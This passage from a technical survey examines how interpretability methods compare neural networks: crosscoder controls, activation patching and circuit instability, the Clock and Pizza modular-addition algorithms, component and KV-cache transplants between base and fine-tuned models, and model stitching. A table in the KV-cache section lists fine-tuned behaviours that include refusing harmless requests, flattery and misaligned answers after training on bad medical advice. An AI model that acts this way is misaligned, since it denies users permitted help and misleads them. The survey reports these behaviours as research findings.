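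They then ablated the latents and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size, using 100 paired tests. Ablation had no detectable effect on the task beyond that of the random changes. The comparison was needed because any large enough disturbance can make a model worse at mathematics, and a researcher could mistake that general damage for evidence that a latent carries a mathematical skill. A sample of 100 could miss a modest effect, though, so the result doesn't show that the latents have no effect.

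Two further controls compared the base model with itself:

| Pair | Latents specific to one side | Recurrence across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Base and fine-tuned model, same texts | Some | Yes |
| Base and base, identical activations | None in any of 12 crosscoders | Not applicable |
| Base and base, separate halves of the data | 50–200 times as many as in the first row | Similar |

The last row involves only one model, so every latent specific to one side is a false difference. These latents probably arise because each latent has a single activation for both sides. When the two sides come from unrelated texts, a latent that responds to flattery in the left-hand text does not help reconstruct the right-hand one, so it keeps a long direction on the left and a short one on the right. The two halves of the data differ in the same way for every crosscoder seed, so false latents can recur across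 seeds as reliably as real ones.

Imperfect pairing could cause milder forms of this problem elsewhere. Models from different developers often divide text into tokens differently, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had to align stretches of text before pairing the activations. Kassem and colleagues include some unpaired activations in their training data. In either case, comparing a model with itself is informative only if that comparison uses the same alignment and mixture of data.

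Fujisawa and Kondo attribute the latents in their real pair to a general drift between the two models' activations. Their finding doesn't contradict the Delta-Crosscoder results. Model organisms have one conspicuous behaviour that their makers trained into them, whereas improvement at mathematics may be spread over many small changes. The methods also differ, since steering tests whether adding enough of a direction can produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the latent. A direction can pass the steering test and fail the ablation test if the model normally produces the behaviour by another route.

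### Controls for a claim about a feature

Reproducibility and causal relevance have to be tested separately, because a latent can have one without the other. Fujisawa and Kondo's latents recurred across seeds but had no detectable effect on the task. Jiralerspong and Bricken's latent for American exceptionalism strongly affected Llama's answers, but it appeared in only two of three crosscoders trained with different seeds.

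In both cases, the seeds are for training the crosscoder, not for fine-tuning the model. If a latent appears in twenty crosscoders trained on the same pair of models, it is a stable description of those two models, but it could be absent from the next model that the same fine-tuning recipe produces.

A claim that fine-tuning created a feature, and that the feature changed the model's behaviour, has to survive several rival explanations:

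| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The latent depends on the crosscoder's random start | Train several crosscoders on the same pair of models |
| The sparsity penalty hid the feature in the base model | Use BatchTopK and check the latent with latent scaling |
| The two sides of the training data differ | Compare the base model with itself, using the same data pipeline |
| Fine-tuning rotated an old direction | Look for the concept in the base model with a linear classifier or a linear map between the models |
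| The feature is old but active in new contexts | Compare where it is active in each model, and steer the base model with it |
| Any fine-tuning would have had this effect | Fine-tune on irrelevant data as a placebo |
| The change is particular to one run | Repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds |
| Any disturbance of that size would change the behaviour | Ablate or steer with random directions of matched size |

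Which controls researchers need depends on the claim. An auditor who only wants to remove a harmful behaviour from one released model can skip the placebo and the repeated fine-tuning, because they only need to know the causal effect in that model. If the auditor also wants to attribute the behaviour to a particular training dataset, they need both controls, and steering can't replace them.

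## Ablation and patching: comparing the circuits found in each network

A list of latents can show which concepts two networks represent differently, but not how either network gets from a prompt to an answer. To study that, researchers use ablation and patching to find which parts of a network a behaviour depends on, and they draw the result as a map called a circuit. The same procedure can produce very different circuits from a single network, so different circuits from two networks don't necessarily mean that the networks work differently.

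### What a patching score measures

A language model should continue the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), and they usually score it by the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Call the prompt x, and let x′ be a corrupted version with the names changed so that it no longer points to Mary. The effect of a component e is

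S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x)),

where Mₑ(x) is the component's activation on prompt x and Y is the score. This is an indirect effect of the kind that Imai and colleagues define, but the treatment is a change of prompt, not a change of training. So patching within a network answers the component question. Doing it in two networks gives two such answers, and still no answer to the mediation question.

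Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. For restoration, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses the fraction recovered,

(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

If the clean score is 3, the corrupted score is −1 and the patch raises it to 2, the fraction is 0.75.

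These measured effects all depend on the replacement value. Suppose a component outputs 11 on prompts where the answer is Mary and 9 on prompts where it is John, and later layers add this number to the score. On a Mary prompt, setting the component's output to zero lowers the score by 11. Replacing it with the average, 10, lowers the score by 1, and patching in the value from a John prompt lowers it by 2. Most of the effect of zeroing comes from a constant part of the output that doesn't depend on the name.

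The strength of the intervention can matter as much. Asiaee compressed one layer of an image classifier from 512 neurons to 256, then swapped internal values between images in the original and the compressed network. The two networks gave the same prediction 98% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% of the time when the chance was 50%. With mild swaps, measuring agreement by predicted labels or by probabilities made no detectable difference. With severe swaps, the two measures gave 0.67 and 0.58 in one comparison, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap. Asiaee therefore recommends stating the inputs and interventions that a score averages over. This makes clear what the score estimates, but Asiaee notes that it doesn't show that the score captures the right causal structure.

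### From scores to a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers describe the network as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. An edge runs from one component to a later one that uses its output. A *circuit* is a part of this graph that connects the input to the output and performs a task nearly as well as the whole network when everything outside it is ablated.

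A popular algorithm, ACDC, finds circuits by elimination. It goes through the edges one at a time, replacing each edge's value with its value on the corrupted prompt. If the KL divergence between the model's original output and its new output stays within τ, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit whose output matches the network's less closely.

When edges are redundant, the circuit ACDC finds depends on the order in which it tests them. Suppose two edges each carry a 1, and the component that receives them outputs 1 if at least one edge carries a 1. Deleting the first edge doesn't change the output, so ACDC removes it. The second edge is now necessary, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had started with the second edge, it would have kept the first instead. The two possible circuits share neither edge, even though the network uses both.

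A high recovery score doesn't show which circuit is right. Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2, and each recovered 96% to 97% of the clean score.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is the best-known case in which researchers concluded that two networks solve the same task by different algorithms. Each network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and must output their sum, wrapping around to 0 after 58. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers that do this perfectly. One had ordinary attention, which weights positions according to their content, and the other had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight.

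Both networks learned to place the numbers around circles. On one such circle, the number a sits at (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k.

The *Clock* algorithm adds angles, just as 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. It relies on the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb,

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

These require multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which ordinary attention can do. The logit for each possible answer c is then cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

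The *Pizza* algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8, directly opposite. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so the network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on. In symbols, the midpoint is

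cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The first factor is negative when the midpoint falls on the far side of the centre. Absolute values remove the sign, and ReLUs can compute them, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The network also has to double the angle, for which it can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The resulting logit is about

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

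The extra factor makes the algorithm weak when a and b are nearly opposite each other on a circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and the logits for all answers are close to zero. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of k, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. The Pizza depends only on the sum of the two positions, so a small change to either one has the same effect on a logit. In the Clock, the effect of changing one position depends on the other. To compare these effects, they measured the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two positions. They also measured *distance irrelevance*, which is low if the correct answer's logit depends mainly on a − b, as it should in the Pizza.

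| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two gradients | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The last row comes from an intervention that deletes everything except a single circle from the number representations. The constant-attention network was then right only 32.8% of the time, and it failed completely at certain values of a − b. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

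They then trained many more networks with random mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza, those with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock, and some in between may have combined the two. Because the mixtures were random, this is much better evidence about the training recipe than one pair of networks would be. However, the comparison covers only networks with circular representations, about a third of the successful one-layer networks.

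### Whether the two algorithms are really different

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The networks follow this procedure only loosely. Neurons that share a value of k narrow the sum down to a group of candidates, and combining a few values of k leaves one answer. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that run the same search with different data structures. Whether the networks use different mechanisms then depends on how much detail a description of a mechanism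 should include.

A stronger objection is that the Clock may not occur in trained networks. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each kind, and examined the pre-ReLU activations of all neurons with the same k together. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc. The Pizza adds two points on a circle, which produces a disc, whereas the Clock should produce only a circle. They prove that the disc must appear if each neuron computes a cosine of a plus a cosine of b, with the same shift in both.

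This is good evidence against describing the ordinary-attention network as a pure Clock. But a shared disc in the first layer doesn't by itself explain why the gradients were nearly identical in one network and not in the other. The two networks could still differ in later steps.

### Many circuits in one network

Researchers disagree about how to describe the modular addition networks, even though they have examined them very closely. For most tasks, nobody has a formula to test, and the evidence is a circuit found by a search. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many circuits would pass the usual tests in a network small enough to check every circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

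They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. On average, a circuit had 536 such interpretations. Some ambiguity is unavoidable, because XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't give a single explanation either. They tried two algorithms and found both, in 159 places altogether, with perfect scores on tests that swapped internal values between inputs.

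Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, but only up to four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one interpretation. These networks are tiny, and it isn't certain that the problem is as bad in language models. Still, if researchers find one circuit in network A and another in network B, both might have been present in A.

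Circuit searches in larger models give unstable results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 and found that the effect of a typical edge varied between prompts by about half its average size. Fast gradient-based approximations, which researchers need for larger models, varied even more.

They then looked for circuits in GPT-2 and two small Llama models, using 100 random resamples of the same prompts. They measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the total number of distinct edges in the two. It averaged 0.56, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher overlap of 0.80. In one Llama model, changing the search settings (how it replaced activations and combined scores across prompts) produced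 a circuit with an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical one.

Some of this instability may come from circuits that approximate the model poorly. The circuits from resampled prompts disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average, and there is little reason to expect bad approximations to match each other. Méloux and colleagues note that the instability could mean there is no unique circuit, but that more data or better estimates might remove some of the variation. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8.

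### Different circuits, same computation

Unstable circuits would matter less if researchers could tell which differences between them affect the computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this within five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Each model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt when the words before it appeared again. The researchers divided words into four sets by how often they occur in the training data and added a control set with a natural mixture of frequencies. They ran ACDC three times on all five sets in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

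In all five models, circuits for words in the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits for words in different bands. The gap was small (0.385 against 0.366 in the largest model), but its confidence interval excluded zero. From this result alone, a researcher could have reported that the models use a separate mechanism for rare words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges that appeared in every condition and added the edges found for only one band. The average improvement on the other conditions was 81–97% of the improvement on the added edges' own band, which is evidence against the added edges doing something special for rare words. Only 1–2% of these band-specific edges appeared in all three runs of the search. Edges shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

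The circuits weren't completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. Their overall conclusion is more convincing because they ran a positive control. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and their tests detected the difference. But they didn't look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so the models could still treat rare words differently at that level.

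The way researchers evaluate a circuit can make it look much more complete than it is. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components, and the circuit includes only two of those edges. Many researchers keep all 50 when they test the circuit, because they ablate whole components rather than single edges. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's edges.

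The opposite mistake is also possible, because one circuit may combine several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that averaging scores over different kinds of prompt can produce such a circuit, and proposes grouping the prompts first. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the circuit for problems with three operands also worked for problems with two, but not the other way round. Two networks could therefore have similar average circuits even if they handle particular kinds of prompt differently.

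To compare two networks, researchers need several circuits from each, so that they can compare the overlap between circuits from different networks with the overlap between circuits from the same network. If one network is a fine-tuned version of the other, their edges correspond, so researchers can also keep only the fine-tuned network's circuit edges in the base network and check whether it still performs the task. If both circuits work equally well in both networks, the difference between the circuits is not evidence that the networks use different mechanisms.

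### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching can also change behaviour through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, u and v. The value of u is 1 on prompts where the answer is Mary and −1 where it is John, but no later layer uses u. Later layers add v to the score for Mary, but v is 0 on every prompt. Copying the whole layer from a Mary prompt into a John prompt changes (u, v) from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which doesn't affect the answer.

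Now suppose a researcher patches only the component along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. This component is 1/√2 on the Mary prompt and −1/√2 on the John prompt, so the patch adds (1, 1) and turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The score for Mary rises because v is now 1. The diagonal direction combines the first coordinate, which distinguishes the prompts but doesn't affect the answer, with v, which affects the answer but is 0 unless patched. The direction therefore seems to carry the information about names, because it distinguishes the prompts and patching it changes the answer.

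Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2024 in *Is this the subspace you are looking for?* According to Lin and Liu, Makelov's team patched what seemed to be the right direction for a feature and got the expected change in behaviour, but activating an orthogonal direction in the same subspace produced the same change. Patching the whole layer would expose the illusion in the toy example. When a search finds such a direction in only one of two networks, the networks may differ only in their dormant weights, not in how they normally choose a name.

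### Testing for a shared algorithm

If a single network has many valid circuits and interpretations, comparing one from each network can't settle whether the networks use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose to compare whole families of networks instead. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test doesn't require anyone to write the interpretations down:

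1. Make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact.
2. Take two variants of network A and one of network B, and measure how well linear maps can translate between their representations.
3. Record whether the first variant of A is at least as close to the second as it is to B's variant.
4. Repeat many times, and do the same with A and B exchanged.

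If the networks share an algorithm, a variant should be closer to its own sibling about half the time. The congruity score is 1 minus the absolute difference between 1 and the sum of the two proportions. Proportions of 0.5 and 0.5 give a congruity of 1, while 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.2.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each with different weights and architectures. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. It therefore distinguished identical algorithms from different ones and gave some indication of how closely the different ones were related.

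Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI, where earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. These results agree with the earlier work but aren't independent of it, because Sun and Toneva used its circuits to decide which parts they could safely change. If those circuits were incomplete, some variants may have used a different algorithm from the original.

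The proofs relate the distance between two interpretations to the distance between the networks' representations. They assume that the two networks have similar outputs, that small changes to a circuit cause only proportionally small changes to the representation, and that the representations preserve the parts of the circuit that matter for the comparison. The upper bound becomes weaker as interpretations become more abstract, because very different networks can then implement the same interpretation.

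A low congruity could have other causes. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in their training data and their tokens, which could make their representations less alike even if they completed the sentence by the same method. Variants of one network keep most of its weights, which favors a high score. Separately trained Pythia models of different sizes also score high, which suggests that shared weights don't explain every high score, but those models share their training data. A stricter test would compare two model families that are known to share an algorithm.

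### Stating the assumptions, and whether it matters

Lin and Liu want researchers to make assumptions like these explicit in their papers. Under their proposal, researchers would state in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim and how the evidence supports it. In the main text, they would number the assumptions, describe what would count against each, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

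Lin and Liu mainly object that researchers treat a good score as if it established the causal claim. They read ten papers closely and judged that five did this outright and three did it in part. The other two, which kept the score and the claim separate, were criticisms of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the proportions don't describe the field.

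The audit of 30 papers is weaker than its size suggests, since it relied on abstracts. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a score for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders. The coders also agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26). Lin and Liu say that their case doesn't depend on these counts, and it is stronger without them. The toy example with u and v is enough to show that a successful patch identifies a mechanism only with a further assumption.

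Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues (2025) discuss this view and give the example of classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different entities but make identical predictions. They also cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who replied to Makelov and colleagues that explanations found by searching for directions can still be used to predict and control what a model does, whichever pathway they work through.

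That answer is reasonable for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. A developer who can reliably stop a model from giving dangerous instructions may not care whether the intervention uses a normal pathway or a dormant one, as long as it also works on new prompts. But the answer doesn't help someone who wants to know whether fine-tuning replaced one mechanism with another. A circuit found in the base network and a different one found in the fine-tuned network could each predict refusals well, and both could already have been valid circuits in the base network.

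## Moving parts of one network into another

Moving a part of one network into another can test whether that part helps explain why the networks behave differently. Comparing circuits is less direct, because even a correct circuit for each network wouldn't show which difference between the circuits causes the difference in behavior. If copying one component's output from a fine-tuned model into its base model makes the base model behave more like the fine-tuned one, that output can carry some of fine-tuning's effect. Transplants come closest to answering the mediation question because they change the suspected internal difference and leave the rest of the receiving network alone. But the result depends on which network receives the part and on whether both networks encode information in the same way.

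### One component, two effects

Suppose a base model answers 20% of test questions correctly and its fine-tuned version answers 80%. Researchers run both models on every question and swap the output of one component:

| | Base component | Fine-tuned component |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the base model | 20 | 50 |
| Rest of the fine-tuned model | 70 | 80 |

Moving the fine-tuned component into the base model raises the score by 30 points, from 20 to 50. Putting the base component into the fine-tuned model lowers the score by only 10, from 80 to 70. So the component accounts for either half or a sixth of the 60-point gain, depending on which model is used for the test.

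Both numbers are indirect effects in Imai and colleagues' sense, but with different treatments held fixed, so each leaves a different direct effect for the rest of the network:

60 = 30 (component, in the base model) + 30 (everything else, from 50 to 80)

60 = 50 (everything else, from 20 to 70) + 10 (component, in the fine-tuned model)

The interaction is the difference between the two component effects, 10 − 30 = −20. It is negative when the changes partly substitute for each other, for instance because fine-tuning strengthened two routes to the same answer, and positive when they depend on each other. If both hybrids had scored 20, the component would have added nothing in the base model and 60 points in the fine-tuned one, and a researcher who patched only into the base model would have dismissed it.

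The ceiling on accuracy can also make the interaction negative, since a model that already gets 70% right has less room to improve. Log-odds have no ceiling, and on that scale the component's effects are 1.39 and 0.54, so the interaction is still negative in this example.

Copying a component's output from one network to another can have a different effect from copying its weights. If fine-tuning changed only layer 3, copying all the activations at layer 20 would still transfer the new behaviour, even though layer 20's weights never changed. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that patching activations between models shows where information takes effect during a run, which may not be where training changed the weights.

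### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) uses transplants to study why fine-tuning on arithmetic makes a language model better at keeping track of objects. It compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Each prompt describes seven objects in seven labelled boxes, and the task is to name what one of the boxes contains.

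They first found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Then they tested the same 72 heads in the other models, replacing the outputs of all other heads with their averages:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

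Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, so the old circuit still works after fine-tuning. It recovers 88–89% of the accuracy of the two arithmetic models, Goat and FLoat. That figure overstates how complete the circuit is, because the full models gained 16 points from fine-tuning and the old circuit alone gained only 6 or 7. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in these models directly, they found 175 heads in each, roughly a superset of the original heads.

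Patching within each model suggested that the heads play the same roles in all four. Some compute the position of the right object in the list, others pass that position on, and a final group, the Value Fetchers, retrieves the object at that position.

Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt, then copied the outputs of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs from Goat or FLoat raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. They conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

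This is good evidence that the gain can pass through the Value Fetchers. It doesn't show that fine-tuning improved the Value Fetchers, because they come last and their outputs depend on the earlier heads. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both the additional heads and improvements in the shared heads contribute to the gain. The transplant also went from the fine-tuned models into the base model, so it measures the equivalent of the 30 points in the example above, not the 10.

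They found it notable that the transplant worked, since fine-tuning could have moved the information into different directions. It probably worked because Goat started as a copy of Llama-7B, with the same heads and the same residual stream coordinates, and fine-tuning then adjusted the weights.

Even when two networks share coordinates, an interpretable difference between them may account for little of the difference in their behavior. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in an interpretable plane into its base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a low-dimensional part of the difference between the models' activations instead raised it to 73.0%, so most of the improvement came from directions outside the plane.

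### Patching in both directions

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped KV caches in both directions between a base model and its fine-tuned version. The KV cache is the information a transformer's attention layers store about each token, usually as a pair of vectors called a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens. Loos and Eberle used the swaps to test whether fine-tuning works by changing how the model processes earlier text or how it produces the next token, for 12 trained behaviours in each of three models.

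| | Fine-tuned model needs its own cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Its cache is enough to change the base model | Answering in German, refusing harmless requests, flattery, misalignment | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| Its cache is not enough | Misalignment in Qwen, if the last prompt token is left out | Extracting records as JSON, parsing, converting spelling to pronunciation |

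The top right cell corresponds to a negative interaction, where either the cache or the new weights alone is enough to produce the behaviour. The bottom left corresponds to a positive one. Most behaviours fell in the other two cells, where both directions agree. For example, Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model never did so on its own, but it did 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout.

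Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can act like a steering signal written into the prompt, which activates behaviour the base model can already produce. This may be specific to light fine-tuning, because models relied less on their caches after training with higher learning rates or on all weights. In the parsing task, fine-tuned models using the base cache fell into repetitive loops in 17–41% of answers, so their lower scores don't measure only how much of the skill the cache carried.

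*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) measured how early and late layers interact by combining the early layers of either the base or the fine-tuned model with the late layers of the other. The score was the logit of the fine-tuned model's preferred token minus the logit of the base model's preferred token, at the first token where the two models disagreed.

| Fine-tuned model | Effect of its late layers on base early layers | Effect on its own early layers | Interaction |
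|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

OpenMath2's late layers work about as well on the base model's activations as on OpenMath2's own, but the instruction-tuned models' late layers lose more than two thirds of their effect when run on the base model's activations. A researcher who tested those layers only inside the fine-tuned models would have thought they were much more self-contained than they are. Differences in coordinates don't seem to explain the interaction, because rotating the activations into alignment barely changed it.

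These models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Two sets of models learned to give identical answers in four formats. One set received ordinary instructions, such as a request for JSON, and the other received made-up codes. The codes raised the interaction in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, though the increase ranged from 3.05 to 9.50 across the three Qwen seeds. This is unusually direct evidence that changing the training recipe can alter how a network divides up a task without changing the answers it learns.

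### Stitching networks with different coordinates

For networks trained separately, copying activations directly fails. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, connected the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another and got an error rate above 99%. They then put a small trainable layer between the two parts, a method now called model stitching:

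1. Take network A up to some layer, and network B from the corresponding layer on. Freeze both.
2. Insert a stitch s between them, usually a linear map plus a constant. In image networks, it applies the same map at every position in the picture.
3. Train only s, so that the combined network B_late(s(A_early(x))) gives the right labels.
4. Compare its error on new images with B's own error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

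Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet as network B, which had an error rate of 43% on ImageNet. With early layers from two other networks, the combined error was:

| Stitched after layer | A trained on ImageNet | A trained on pictures of places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% |

The early layers were almost interchangeable, and the later ones less so, especially when the networks had learned different tasks.

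In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) found closer agreement. Stitching together two networks that differed only in random seed lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, at any layer and in several architectures. Replacing the early layers of a network trained with labels with those of a network that had learned its features without labels lowered accuracy by up to about 5 points. Early layers from a network trained on more data improved a network trained on less. Bansal and colleagues concluded that successful networks learn similar representations.

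Stitching has an advantage over CKA. Adding 1,000 random numbers to a layer lowers CKA, but a stitch can ignore them. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the networks differed mainly in ways irrelevant to the task. That conclusion holds only if a successful stitch shows that two representations hold the same information.

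### What the stitch can learn

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that a stitch can succeed even when the two networks represent different information. They gave each handwritten digit its own background colour. One network had learned to classify by colour and ignore the digit, and another had learned the reverse. The colour network's early layers stitched successfully into the digit network at every layer they tried.

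To rule out the possibility that the colour network had passed on information about shape, they used plain coloured squares with no digits, both to train the early layers and to train and test the stitch. The receiving network had been trained only on grey digits, on which it scored 99.0%. With the stitch, it classified the coloured squares with 100% accuracy.

For example, suppose the colour network represents red as (1, 0) and green as (0, 1), while the digit network represents "0" as (5, 2) and "1" as (−1, 4). The matrix with columns (5, 2) and (−1, 4) sends red to "0" and green to "1". Swapping its columns sends red to "1" and green to "0". The stitch is trained with the labels, so it can learn whichever pairing gives a low loss.

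Ten classes are hardly more difficult. A linear map plus a constant can send ten cluster centres to any ten targets if the centres span nine dimensions, and a stitch between layers with 512 channels has over 262,000 weights. The sending network only has to separate the classes. Smith and colleagues found that clusters of random noise, one per class, worked in place of a sending network. Accuracy fell when they made the clusters noisier and harder to separate. They also stitched a network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that pictures of a 7 counted as an 8, and this worked in the later layers.

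Bansal and colleagues had anticipated that a flexible stitch might do the learning itself. As a control, they stitched in an untrained network, which gave a high penalty except in the early layers. But this control doesn't cover the colour network, whose activations separate the classes much better than an untrained network's. They also found that stitches covering larger patches of the picture performed about the same. This doesn't rule out the problem either, because the smallest stitch can already pair up ten clusters.

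A less flexible stitch would reduce the risk. A rotation, for instance, preserves distances, so it couldn't move red and green, which are 1.4 apart, to targets 6.3 apart. But a rotation would also fail on two networks that differ only by a stretch that the next layer undoes. With any kind of stitch, failure is ambiguous because training may have missed a good one.

Another remedy is *direct matching*, which trains the stitch, without labels, to reproduce the activations that network B would normally have on the same picture. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested each kind of stitch by using it to find which layer of a network is most similar to a given layer of the same network. The answer should always be the layer itself. Direct matching was right every time, but stitches trained on labels were right only 64% of the time for ResNet-18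 and 24% for a small vision transformer. They argue that label-trained stitches produce activations unlike any the receiving layers normally get, which happen to yield the correct label.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, deal more directly with networks that use different information. For each training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until network A's early layers respond almost as they did to the original. They then train the stitch on these artificial pictures to imitate network B. If A responds only to colour, an artificial picture must have the right colour but need not contain a recognisable digit, so the stitch can learn little about digits from B's response to it. When tested on ordinary pictures, this version revealed differences that ordinary stitching had missed between networks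 relying on different cues.

### Straight lines between two networks

Instead of combining layers, researchers can also combine weights. If two networks with the same architecture have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the networks on the straight line between them have weights

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1.

Two networks are *linearly mode connected* if there is no loss barrier between them, meaning the loss along the straight line between their weights never rises above a linear interpolation between the losses at its ends.

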